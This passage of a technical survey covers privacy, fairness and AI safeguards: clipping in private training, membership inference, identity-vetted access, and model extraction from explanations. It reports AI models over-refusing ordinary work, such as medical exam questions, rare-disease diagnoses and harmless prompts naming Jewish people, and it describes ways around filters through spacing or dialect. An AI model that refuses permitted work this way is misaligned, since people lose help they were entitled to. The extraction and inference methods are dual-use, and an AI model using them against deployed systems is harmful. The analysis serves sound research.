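Clipping at a limit of 1 leaves the majority unchanged and cuts the minority's share of the total from about 21% to about 6%. The noise makes this worse because it is about 3% of the majority's total and 40% of the minority's.

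The minority's gradients are large because the model is still making mistakes on those records, and their extra influence would normally correct those mistakes. Limiting the group to about 6% of the influence weakens that correction, even though this share may seem fair for a group with 5% of the records. Raising the limit to 4 restores the minority's share but quadruples the noise. The noise is still 40% of the minority's total, and it rises to 11% of the majority's.

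### Which groups lose accuracy

In 2019, Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov reported that DP-SGD can widen the accuracy gap between well-represented and underrepresented groups. Cresswell cites later work that identifies uneven clipping as the main cause.

In 2023 Mangold and colleagues proved a limit on how much private training can change standard measures of fairness. According to Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, the change shrinks as the model's margins grow, meaning that its answers become more clear-cut. The limit is therefore less reassuring for a small group whose members lie close to the boundary between two answers, since a little noise can change the answers they get. Suleymanov and colleagues also cite a study by Hansen and colleagues in which private training sometimes reduced disparities when developers combined it with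 a method that protects the worst-off group.

Their own audit suggests that other factors matter besides being in a minority. They trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, with and without differential privacy. They divided people by group and by whether the correct answer for them was "favourable", meaning that it benefits the person. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for three of their data sets. MEPS is a US survey of medical spending.

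| Data | Disadvantaged group, unfavourable | Advantaged group, unfavourable | Disadvantaged group, favourable | Advantaged group, favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customers, by age | +4.1 | +1.6 | −39.7 | −35.0 |
| Criminal defendants, by race | +12.8 | +13.9 | −29.9 | −36.7 |
| MEPS, by race | +2.3 | +5.2 | −25.4 | −33.1 |

The private forests gave the unfavourable answer more often, which harmed people in both groups who should have received the favourable one. The advantaged group lost more in two of the three cases. So the harm depended much more on the correct answer than on the group. Random forests don't learn from gradients, so clipping can't be the cause here, but Suleymanov and colleagues report the same pattern for neural networks trained with DP-SGD.

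The effect of rarity was clearer in an artificial data set of 2,500 records, where people in the small group with the unfavourable answer made up about 2% of the records. Accuracy for them fell by 25.5 points, while it changed by no more than about two points for any other subgroup.

A group can be rare in the data without being disadvantaged in society. Among the criminal defendants, white people count as the advantaged group but are the smaller one. With intermediate privacy limits (ε of 3 or 5), accuracy fell by up to 49 points for white defendants who should have received the favourable answer, and they usually remained more exposed to membership inference than the other subgroups.

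Many of the fairness measures in the audit improved after private training. Suleymanov and colleagues warn that this often happened because accuracy fell for all groups, which left less room for a gap between them.

### Whose privacy is protected

Private training can also protect some groups better than others. In *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how well an attacker could tell whether a record was in the training data, expressed as an advantage over guessing. An attacker who is right 60% of the time has an advantage of 2 × 60 − 100, or 20 points. The table shows the gap in advantage, in points, between the most and least exposed groups.

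| Data | Ordinary training | DP-SGD | DP-SGD with group-specific clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 4.92 | 3.54 | 2.92 |
| Face photographs | 1.75 | 1.19 | 0.74 |
| Law students | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Census records | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

DP-SGD reduced the difference on every data set but did not eliminate it. The largest differences are between digits, which are classes, not groups of people. The differences in the other three rows are less than two points.

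The choice of cut-off can reverse an audit's conclusion. Earlier audits used one cut-off for all records or one for each group. On the digits, an audit with a single cut-off suggested that DP-SGD had slightly widened the difference, from 2.45 points to 2.63. Yang and colleagues strengthened the attack by setting a separate cut-off for each record. They found that the difference was larger to begin with and that DP-SGD had narrowed it.

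Yang and colleagues also found that the groups with the most influence on training were the most exposed. Their version of DP-SGD therefore sets a lower clipping limit for those groups. This makes privacy more equal, but it could make accuracy less equal. In the example above, halving the minority's limit from 1 to 0.5 would cut its share of the total from 6% to 3%. They report that in practice their method did not make outcomes less fair than ordinary DP-SGD, although any existing unfairness remained. On the digits, overall accuracy fell from 94.5% with ordinary DP-SGD to 92.6%.

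### A filter that removes the most exposed records

A defence published in August 2026 combines private training with filtering. Modi and colleagues point out that the formal privacy limit covers the worst case, while a test attack shows only what current attackers can achieve. They try to make current attacks less successful without weakening the formal limit.

Their method trains a model with DP-SGD and periodically gives each record a score, such as the size of its gradient or how badly the model gets it wrong. The version that treats classes separately then drops a fixed number of the highest-scoring records from each class. The score depends only on the record and the privately trained model, so the filter doesn't weaken the formal privacy guarantee. For instance, suppose one data set has scores of 9, 7, 3 and 2, and another has the same records plus one that scores 8. Dropping the top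 two from each leaves 3 and 2 in the first and 7, 3 and 2 in the second, so the two sets still differ by only one record.

Modi and colleagues planted unusual records in the training data and tried to detect them in the trained model. With the filter, they found almost no leakage in several tests, and accuracy hardly fell.

One experiment used coloured handwritten digits to test which examples the filter removes. Most even digits are red and most odd digits are blue, so blue even digits and red odd digits are the minorities.

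| Share of images in the majority colour | Majority images removed (even, odd) | Minority images removed (even, odd) |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 1.2%, 1.1% | 100%, 100% |
| 95% | 0.3%, 0.6% | 27.6%, 21.4% |
| 90% | 0.5%, 0.8% | 12.2%, 8.6% |
| 75% | 0.8%, 1.1% | 4.3%, 3.2% |

In each of these versions, the filter removed roughly 1.6% of all images. When minority images made up 5% of the data, they accounted for about three quarters of the removals. When they made up only 0.5%, the filter removed every one of them. Accuracy also fell more for the minorities.

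Modi and colleagues reply that these records most need protection. They trained models without the filter on the version where 75% of the images had the majority colour, and measured how much a planted record leaked. On the same scale as ε, the leakage was 1.145 for a minority record and 0.043 for a majority record. This means a minority record could make some result of training about 3.1 times as likely, and a majority record only about 1.04 times. The estimates rely on statistical shortcuts that can exaggerate leakage, but those shortcuts alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

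The people whom the filter excludes may therefore gain privacy but lose accuracy. Whether that is a good exchange depends on what the model is for. A patient with a rare disease might accept a less accurate film recommendation in return for privacy, but probably not a less accurate diagnosis.

Removing outliers can expose the records that remain, so Modi and colleagues also checked whether their filter did this. No remaining record leaked as much as their planted record did under ordinary DP-SGD.

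### Fairness methods can expose small groups

Fairness training can also harm privacy, because giving small groups more influence on a model can make it memorise their records more strongly, as Cresswell explains. In 2021 Chang and Shokri found that fairness training can widen the difference in privacy risk between groups.

Small groups are vulnerable even without such methods. Suleymanov and colleagues estimate how much a model's answer on a record depends on having trained on that record. If the model learns about each group more or less separately, this signal is proportional to

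$$\frac{1}{n_g}$$

where n_g is the number of training records from the group. Each record in a group of 50 would then leave a signal 20 times as strong as one in a group of 1,000. In their experiments, the smallest subgroups were consistently the most exposed, whichever fairness method they used.

The fairness methods themselves had less consistent effects. Suleymanov and colleagues tested five methods on ten versions of six data sets, using attacks tailored to each subgroup. One method, which enforces a fairness rule during training, reduced the risk most for random forests but did badly on single decision trees and neural networks. Another, which gives more weight to underrepresented records, usually reduced the risk slightly.

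The second result is possible because extra weight, though it gives each record more influence, can also help the model learn the group's general pattern. The model then does nearly as well on new members of the group as on those it trained on, which makes it harder for an attacker to tell the two apart. Either effect can outweigh the other.

A method that adjusts the model's answers after training reduced the attacks' success to about the level of guessing, but it shifted errors between groups unpredictably. Overall accuracy stayed within about three points for all five methods, while accuracy for individual subgroups moved by as much as 33 points.

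The audit therefore doesn't support a general rule that fairness methods harm privacy. A test can also miss the harm. Cresswell notes that fairness training can protect against standard membership inference while making models more vulnerable to attacks that take people's groups into account.

### Checking for bias requires sensitive data

A developer who doesn't know people's ethnicity can't measure disparities between ethnic groups, filter each group separately, set group-specific clipping limits or assemble a balanced set of trusted examples. Cresswell points out that characteristics such as age, gender and race are often what privacy protection should cover, and that collecting and storing them exposes people to leaks and hacking. Developers who instead guess which records belong to small groups run into the earlier problem that poisoned records look much like those records.

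Article 10(5) of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, addressed this dilemma. It allowed providers of high-risk AI systems, in exceptional cases, to process special categories of personal data, such as ethnicity, health and religion, if this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Age and sex are not special categories under EU law, so providers did not need this permission to check for gaps between men and women.

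The provider had to meet six conditions to use sensitive data to correct bias. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, had to be inadequate for the purpose. The provider had to limit reuse of the sensitive data and protect them with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms in place of names. It had to control and document who could see the data. It could not pass them to anyone else. It had to delete them once it had corrected the bias or the retention period had ended, whichever came first. Its records had to explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not do. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so the current conditions may differ.

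These conditions reduce the risk of a leak, but the duty to delete the data could make later checks harder. If a provider corrects a bias, deletes the sensitive data, and then adds a poison filter or switches to private training, it may need to collect the same data again to find out whether the bias has returned.

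## Safeguards and identity checks: who is wrongly refused

A guardrail blocks requests or answers that the developer considers harmful, so a person whose harmless question looks suspicious gets no answer. This affects people immediately, whereas a poison filter that discards an unusual record affects them later, through the model's mistakes. Companies also reserve some of their most dangerous tools for people whose identity they have checked, and those checks can wrongly refuse someone, whatever they ask.

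### How a guardrail decides

Developers build guardrails into a language model, around it, or both. To build in refusals, they collect ratings of the model's answers and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then train the language model further to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters preferred refusals over bomb-making instructions, the language model learns to refuse requests for them. A guardrail around the model is usually a filter, a separate classifier that estimates the probability that a request or answer is harmful and blocks it if that probability is above a threshold.

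Nobody can list every dangerous request, so both kinds of safeguard depend on learned features. Suppose most training examples that mention a certain religion are insults. The religion's name then helps predict harm, so the filter counts it as evidence of harm even when someone asks for a recipe for one of that religion's holidays.

Sometimes formatting triggers a refusal. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) describes an audit that sent the same forty digits to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with and without spaces between them. The model never refused the digits without spaces, but it refused 44% of the requests with spaces, and the system labelled those refusals "cyber". In November the auditors ran four sets of repeat tests and saw no refusals, perhaps because Anthropic had changed the filter. Basing a decision on spacing is also bad for security, because an attacker can easily change the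 spacing.

### How small differences add up

Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests from group A and 3% of those from group B. The numbers are invented.

| Group | Harmless requests | False-alarm rate | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900,000 | 1% | 9,000 |
| B | 100,000 | 3% | 3,000 |
| Both | 1,000,000 | 1.2% | 12,000 |

Group B sends a tenth of the requests but receives a quarter of the wrongful refusals. A company that publishes only the overall rate would report 1.2%, close to group A's rate.

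The difference is easier to notice for someone who uses the system often. If f is the false-alarm rate and each request is an independent chance of a mistake, the probability of at least one wrongful refusal in n requests is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

After 50 requests, that is 39% for a member of group A and 78% for a member of group B.

Harmful requests are probably rare, which would make most refusals mistakes. If another 1,000 requests were harmful and the filter caught 95% of them, it would block 950 harmful requests and 12,000 harmless ones. The company could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but more harmful requests would get through. It could also look for better features, which might improve both figures.

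### Refusals that depend on who is mentioned

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on four sets of prompts. Two of the tested models also judged the answers. The table shows results for five of the models on OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts resemble dangerous ones.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts that produced harmful output |
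|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless prompts had almost no correlation with the rate of producing harmful output (r = −0.03). Llama-3-8B refused about 14 times as many harmless prompts as Qwen-2.5-7B and still produced slightly more harmful output, so its extra refusals did not make it safer than Qwen.

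On a set of statements about different groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of harmless prompts overall, but 16.32% of those that mentioned Jewish people and 11.52% of those that mentioned Latinos. The related Llama-3-8B refused a prompt from a writer who was proud to be Jewish, replying that it could not produce anything discriminatory.

These models are well behind the current leaders, but commercial filters have had a similar fault. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) reports that several companies' moderation services flagged too much harmless speech about Black, Muslim, Jewish and LGBTQIA+ people. The services relied heavily on identity words, so they also flagged people who were answering hate speech or using a reclaimed slur. They often missed hate speech against the same groups when it didn't contain the expected words.

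More refusals can also mean more protection for a group. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested harmful prompts, which models should refuse. Every model tested refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists. Americans, Canadians and French people were among the nationalities with the lowest refusal rates. Al Hasan and Biswas found that some models protected disabled people poorly. Airavata produced harmful output for 8.99% of the toxic prompts about mental disability, the highest rate for any group in any model. A fair guardrail therefore needs similar rates across groups both for refusing harmless prompts and for answering harmful ones, as equalised odds requires.

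Pictures can lead to uneven refusals, as words can. *VISTA* (2026) compared how often six models declined to answer questions about a person in a photograph. Qwen2-VL declined for 50.8% of Asian people and 35.4% of Black people. Phi-3.5-Vision declined for 64.7% of Asian people and 49.1% of Middle Eastern people. The other four models, including GPT-4o-mini, declined at most 2.2% of the time for any group, so large gaps are evidently avoidable, at least for this task.

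### Stated identity and dialect

A person may also state their identity or reveal it through how they write. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tried to separate the two. They asked models to complete about 2,200 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. Some requests opened with "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive; I need help with this", or the same words with "White" or "Singaporean" in place of "Black". Others stated no identity and worded the instruction in standard English, African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or Singlish, the English of Singapore.

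One of the two models, Qwen-3-VL-8B, never refused. The other, Gemma-3-12B, failed to complete 1,743 sentences. After adjusting for the difficulty of each sentence, Haq and Saldías estimate that stating a Black identity raised the probability of refusal by 7.5 percentage points compared with stating a white one. Only 38 of the failures were outright refusals. The rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, and their distribution gives a more complicated picture than the headline:

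| How the request began | Evasions | Share of requests (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Black identity stated | 630 | 29% |
| White or Singaporean identity stated | 848 | 19% |
| AAVE, no identity stated | 116 | 5% |
| Standard English, no identity stated | 95 | 4% |
| Singlish, no identity stated | 16 | 1% |

For AAVE, the table doesn't support Haq and Saldías's conclusion that dialect works as a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards. The model evaded AAVE requests slightly more often than standard English requests that stated no identity, and less often only than requests that began with a personal introduction. Singlish did reduce evasions. The introduction itself seems to have confused the model, whatever race it mentioned, and asking for the full prompt is a reasonable reply to half a sentence. But the three introductions differed by only one word, so the extra evasions for Black users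 do depend on race, whether or not safety training caused them.

The dialect was also artificial. Haq and Saldías changed only the instruction, with the help of a language model, and note that native speakers might write differently.

Dialect could affect what a language model learns to refuse through the reward model used in training. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on matched texts in African American Language and mainstream English. The reward models agreed with human preferences about 4% less often on the African American Language texts, and frequently scored those texts lower. A language model trained on such scores could learn the same preference, but the study did not measure refusals.

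### Languages with less training data

In less common languages, models often make the opposite mistake and answer requests they should refuse. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) compared refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in languages with plentiful and scarce training data. Where data was scarce, models refused fewer harmful requests but still answered harmless ones, so the gap was not simply a general failure to follow instructions.

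The paper traces the failure to the last step of the decision. A network represents a request as a long list of numbers, h, and harmful requests shift that list in a particular direction, v. The shift was still there in the scarcer languages, so a simple test could often tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but it was smaller and didn't reliably set off a refusal. The researchers then strengthened it by hand in Qwen2.5-7B:

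$$h' = h+\lambda v$$

With a large enough λ, the model refused harmful requests again, though lower-resource languages needed a larger λ. A developer could apply a correction like this to each language, but would need to check that the model didn't start refusing harmless requests as well.

Separate filters have a similar weakness. *AfriGuard* (2026) reports that filters for ten African languages did better in English, including one trained specifically on African and English data. The F1 score used combines missed harm and false alarms, so it doesn't show how many mistakes were wrongful refusals.

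### Medical and biological questions

The largest false-refusal rates in recent models concern topics rather than groups of people. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) gave four models standard medical tests in summer 2026 and counted refusals separately from wrong answers. Claude Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions on MedQA, which resembles the US medical licensing exam, and 20.0% on PubMedQA, which asks about research abstracts. GPT-5 and two earlier Claude models refused at most 0.4% of the questions on either test.

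The questions Fable 5 refused weren't especially hard. It missed 258 questions on MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, mostly by refusing to answer. All three other models answered 215 of those same questions correctly. When Fable 5 did answer, it was right 96.6% of the time. About 92% of its refusals were on questions from the first part of the exam, which covers basic science, perhaps because a question about how a receptor works can resemble one about how to interfere with it.

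On RareBench, which lists a patient's symptoms and asks for ten possible diagnoses, Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases. The other models refused none. Okonkwo and colleagues removed the prompt's medical role-play and reran the refused cases, and Fable 5 still refused 1,011. In this second run, refusal rates across the four collections of cases ranged from 48.8% to 99.7%. The collection with the highest rate consists largely of children with inherited metabolic disorders, such as phenylketonuria. In the collection with the lowest rate, the cases that Fable 5 answered were mostly adults with autoimmune diseases.

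A filter presumably meant to stop biological weapons blocked help for some of the patients who are hardest to diagnose. The reason isn't clear. Okonkwo and colleagues ruled out the length of the symptom list and mentions of early death as causes, and the model answered two Marfan syndrome cases from the same collection but refused a third. Anthropic's documentation describes passing blocked questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, but the researchers saw no sign of this in 1,945 refusals. A hospital using the same connection would have had to send the question to another model itself.

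Counting refusals alone would not show whether a guardrail can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. Youden's J measures this:

$$J=\Pr(\text{refuse}\mid\text{dangerous})-\Pr(\text{refuse}\mid\text{harmless})$$

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) compares 19 models on 141 protein-design prompts, using a score that is 0 for a model that refuses everything or nothing and 1 for a perfect guardrail. The prompts come in sets of three that ask for the same task on different targets: a harmless human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, and one from a toxin or an organism under special legal controls. The last kind isn't always dangerous, since vaccine researchers work on such proteins too.

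Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but ranked only seventh in refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the riskiest targets. Nearly all refusals from Anthropic's service (99.8%) carried the same reason code, which suggests that they came from a fixed filter rather than the model's handling of each case.

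*BioFirewall* (2026) reports how two other Claude models screened biological sequences. Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of toxins and 37.6% of harmless sequences, so its J is about 0.45. Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% and 6.6%, so its J is about 0.70. Compared with Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 would refuse about six fewer of every 100 toxins and 31 fewer of every 100 harmless sequences. Whether that is better depends on how much worse it is to miss a toxin than to refuse a harmless sequence.

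### Whether newer safeguards make fewer mistakes

Newer models don't always refuse less. Fable 5 and Opus 4.7 both did worse than their predecessors in the tests above. But there is good evidence that developers can reduce false refusals without weakening a filter. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's filters wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in one general test and 26.05% in GPQA, a much harder one. Among filters that were equally resistant to attack, larger ones generally flagged fewer harmless questions. A small filter may be unable to tell difficult chemistry from dangerous chemistry, in which case part of the problem is the cost of running a larger one. The reported rates compare subjects, so they don't show whether the filters wrongly flag some groups of people more than others.

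Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) did break the trend down by group in *No for Some, Yes for Others*. They told 16 open models to answer as one of 15 kinds of person, such as a Muslim or a transgender woman, while doing simple tasks such as rating how offensive a text was. The table gives the share of rating requests the models refused, averaged over the 15 personas.

| Older model | Refused | Newer model | Refused |
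|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 87.36% | Llama3.1-8B | 6.12% |
| Llama3-8B | 23.45% | Llama3.2-3B | 0.10% |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 17.27% | Qwen2.5-32B | 0% |
| Gemma-7B | 0.19% | Gemma2-9B | 13.18% |

Over this task and a similar one about politeness, the 16 models refused an average of 14.67% of requests with a Black persona, 12.34% with a white one and 4.24% with an able-bodied one. Any mention of race seems to have raised the refusal rate, with "Black" raising it more than "white". In the best of the newer models, refusals are so rare that the disparity must be small. With 15 equally common personas and an average of 0.10%, no persona can have a rate above 1.5%. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that the choice of model and task matters more than the persona, and that earlier studies overestimated the effect of personas.

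But as with the retrained spam filter, the average can improve while the gap between groups widens, so developers would have to publish false refusal rates for each group. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) shows this is practical for languages, since it lists false refusals for each language before and after new safety training, including 16 languages that the training left out.

### Checking the person instead of the request

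For some requests, no filter can be accurate, however large. A request to find the flaw in a piece of software may read the same whether it comes from the software's owner or a thief. The only useful difference is who is asking, so OpenAI has built a programme that refuses fewer requests from people it has vetted.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme began in February 2026 alongside a model called GPT-5.3-Codex, according to *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). It offered individuals an automated identity check, Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced plans to expand access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The company also released a model that refused security work less often. Axios' *OpenAI opens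 powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a move from limiting what models can do towards checking who uses them.

In August OpenAI divided the programme, now called Daybreak, into two tiers. Blue gives a wider set of organisations general models for work such as responding to an attack, while Red adds specialised models for finding flaws, according to ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model*. Moon (2026) reported the same split in *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*.

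OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-6 Astra. The company rates a model "Critical" if, among other things, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help. In August, according to ITPro, OpenAI's tests suggested that Astra was the company's first model to reach that level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra wherever that work could not meet stricter security controls.

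By late November customers could use Astra, but generally only organisations approved for Red got fewer refusals from it. The table summarises OpenAI's stated rules for some of its models. Users who get "fewer refusals" can still be refused, because other safeguards still apply.

| Model | Not approved | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
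| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Separate approval needed |

Applicants may have to prove who they are and describe their organisation, its security skills and the work they plan to do. OpenAI then weighs identity, risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Individuals must be at least 18 and can apply only for Blue, though a few have Red as an exception. Paying customers have no right to approval. Nobody may use the access for outside clients or on systems they have no permission to test.

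The main argument for the programme is that blocking everyone hurts defenders most, since attackers can look for unguarded tools elsewhere. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told ITPro that the people who responded to the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, could not use frontier models during the incident. He expects Blue to solve that problem. Vetting also means OpenAI does not have to weaken its safeguards for the general public. OpenAI is offering defenders $1 billion in credits, according to its *Daybreak* page.

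The objection is that these rules favour large, established organisations. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software may have no employer to apply through, and so can't apply for Red. Someone abroad may hold documents that an automated check can't read, and a small firm that tests other companies' systems might struggle with the ban on serving outside clients. OpenAI's guidance gives no approval rates by country, size of organisation or type of applicant, so outsiders can't tell how often the programme turns away legitimate defenders, or whether small and foreign ones fare worse. The credits may help small teams, but only if the programme approves them.

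### Face checks

Remote identity checks often compare a selfie with the photograph on a document. An attacker could hold up someone else's picture or wear a mask, so many systems add a liveness check, meant to confirm that a real face is in front of the camera. *Security and Privacy Product Inclusion* (2024) gives the two standard error rates: the share of attacks that the check accepts as genuine, and the share of genuine faces that it rejects as attacks.

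A stricter check accepts fewer impostors but refuses more genuine users, and refusals can rise more steeply for some people than for others. Suppose a check gives each face a score, and genuine faces average 3 in group A and 2.5 in group B, perhaps because the camera captures group B less clearly. The scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Lowest score accepted | Group A wrongly rejected | Group B wrongly rejected | Gap |
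|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 4.4 points |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 15.9% | 9.2 points |

The stricter setting blocks more masks and photographs but more than doubles the gap. A person wrongly refused by a face check may lose access to the whole service, whereas a chatbot user can reword a refused question.

*Architectural Bias in Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which face recognition and liveness checks both made significantly more errors on people with darker skin. It attributes the disparity to training data that underrepresented darker-skinned people and to darker skin reflecting less light under ordinary camera settings.

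The second cause affects hand-designed features too. Early liveness checks, for example, used a fixed formula to describe the fine texture of an image, because paper and screens have a different texture from skin. That formula depends on reflected light, so it worked less well for darker skin.

The same paper describes FairSWAP, which creates additional training images. The method improved results across groups without making the check worse at detecting attacks. But *Security and Privacy Product Inclusion* notes that researchers have studied fairness much less for liveness checks than for face recognition, partly because most public collections of test images don't record the characteristics of the people in them.

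## Explanation and disclosure against secrecy

Unlike an identity check, which keeps some people away from a model, secrecy lets them use it while hiding how it decides. An explanation that helps a refused loan applicant can also help a fraudster, and how much it reveals depends on the model and the kind of explanation.

### One query for a linear model

Many explanations report how strongly each feature affects the answer. The most basic version is the gradient, which gives the change in the score for a small change in each feature. For a linear model with weights w and a constant b,

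$$f(x)=w\cdot x+b\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad \nabla f(x)=w$$

The gradient is the same for every input, so a single explanation reveals every weight. For the toy spam filter, the explanation would show +1 for "free", +2 for "prize" and −2 for "meeting", whatever message the sender asked about. A charity whose raffle announcement went to the spam folder could use these weights to see which words to avoid, but a spammer could also use them to see that one "meeting" cancels one "prize".

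If the filter returned only scores, the spammer would need three test messages, one for each word. A linear model with 3,072 inputs would take about 3,072 queries, or more if it returned only a verdict.

Presenting the explanation differently does little to hide the weights. Some methods multiply each weight by the feature's value to show how many points each word contributed. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, point out that attackers know their own input, so they can undo the multiplication. A word that isn't in the message contributes nothing, which hides its weight, but the spammer can send a message that contains all three words.

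Turning the score into a probability p doesn't hide the weights either. With the standard logistic formula, the gradient is p(1 − p) times the weights. If p is 0.8, then p(1 − p) is 0.16, so a feature with a gradient of 0.32 has a weight of 0.32 / 0.16, or 2.

### Rebuilding a network from its explanations

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, extended the attack to networks with one hidden layer of h units:

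$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i\,\max(A_i\cdot x,\ 0)$$

Each unit is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the network is linear and its gradient stays the same. When unit i switches, the gradient jumps by w_i A_i or its negative, which are that unit's own parameters. The attacker can therefore recover the units one at a time:

1. Choose a random line through the space of inputs.
2. Search along it, halving the interval each time, for two nearby points with different gradients.
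3. Subtract one gradient from the other to get a unit's parameters, apart from their sign.
4. Repeat for every unit, then use the network's ordinary answers to work out the signs.

The number of queries grows roughly as h log h, where h is the number of hidden units, and doesn't depend on the number of inputs. With answers alone, it would grow with the number of inputs times h, which is about 300,000 for a network with 3,072 inputs and 100 hidden units. The proof assumes that no unit's parameters are a combination of the others'.

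For other networks, Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match both the answers and the gradients of the original.

| Network copied | Queries with gradients | Queries with answers only |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, handwritten digits | 1 | 784 |
| Small image network, handwritten digits | 10 | 1,000 |
| Small image network, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 10,000 |

The advantage was smaller for two larger standard designs, where gradients cut the queries needed for 75% accuracy only about tenfold. A gradient also contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, so, as expected, it reveals as much as many ordinary answers. But the attacker didn't need realistic images. When the attacker queried the small digit network with random noise, the copy reached 84% accuracy after ten gradient queries, compared with 71% after 10,000 ordinary ones.

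For a loan applicant, a counterfactual such as "you would have got the loan if you had earned $3,000 more" is more useful than a list of gradients. But it also shows an attacker a point just across the boundary between refusal and approval. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In one, Aïvodji and colleagues used 1,000 queries with counterfactuals to build a copy that matched the original model's predictions on census data about 93% of the time. In another, Khouna and colleagues recovered some decision trees exactly. Offering several different counterfactuals gives applicants more ways to qualify, but it also makes the model easier to copy.

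### Explanations that reveal people's records

A model is usually more certain about records it trained on. A small change to such a record hardly affects the answer, so the gradient tends to be small. Shokri and colleagues turned this into a membership inference attack. They measured how much the values in an explanation φ vary across its n features,

$$\text{Var}(\varphi)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\varphi_i-\bar\varphi)^2$$

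and guessed that the record was in the training data if the result was below a threshold. Half the records they tested were in the training data, so guessing at random would be right 50% of the time.

| Data | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Did the gradient attack beat guessing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping histories | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Texas hospital stays | 98% | 52% | Yes |
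| CIFAR-10 | 93% | 53% | No |
| CIFAR-100 | 97% | 29% | No |
| Patients with diabetes | 64% | 61% | No |
| Census records | 85% | 85% | No |

The last two models did about as well on new records as on the ones they were trained on, which left little for any attack to detect. The image models overfit, but their gradients varied too much between images for the threshold to work. The explanation added nothing if the attacker already knew the model's loss on a record, so this kind of leak matters most when a service returns only a verdict and an explanation.

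Explanations are much riskier when they include training examples. A lender might justify a refusal by showing the past applications that influenced it most, which are other people's records. Shokri and colleagues could reconstruct almost an entire training set from such explanations when the data had many features. Records from minorities were at particular risk, as they are in membership inference generally.

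Attacks did no better than guessing against two popular explanation methods, LIME and SmoothGrad. LIME fits a simple model to the answers for many altered copies of an input, and SmoothGrad averages the gradients of noisy copies. Shokri and colleagues suspected that the attacks failed because the altered copies are unlike anything in the training data, so the explanations partly describe how the model behaves on inputs it will never receive. If so, the privacy comes from a flaw in the explanations. SmoothGrad did not keep the model itself secret, since Milli and colleagues found it as useful as plain gradients for copying the model.

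Later attacks have succeeded against both methods. Oksuz and colleagues describe one by Liu and colleagues, which alters the parts of an image that an explanation marks as most or least important and records how the model's confidence falls. With any of seven explanation methods, including LIME and SmoothGrad, the attack identified 2.2% to 3.7% of the CIFAR-100 training images while wrongly flagging 0.1% of other images as training images. That is a small share, but an attacker could be fairly sure about the images it identified.

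A version of the attack that used no explanations also did much better than older attacks, so the explanations can't take all the blame. Oksuz and colleagues recommend measuring only what they add:

$$\Delta = M(\text{answers and explanations})-M(\text{answers only})$$

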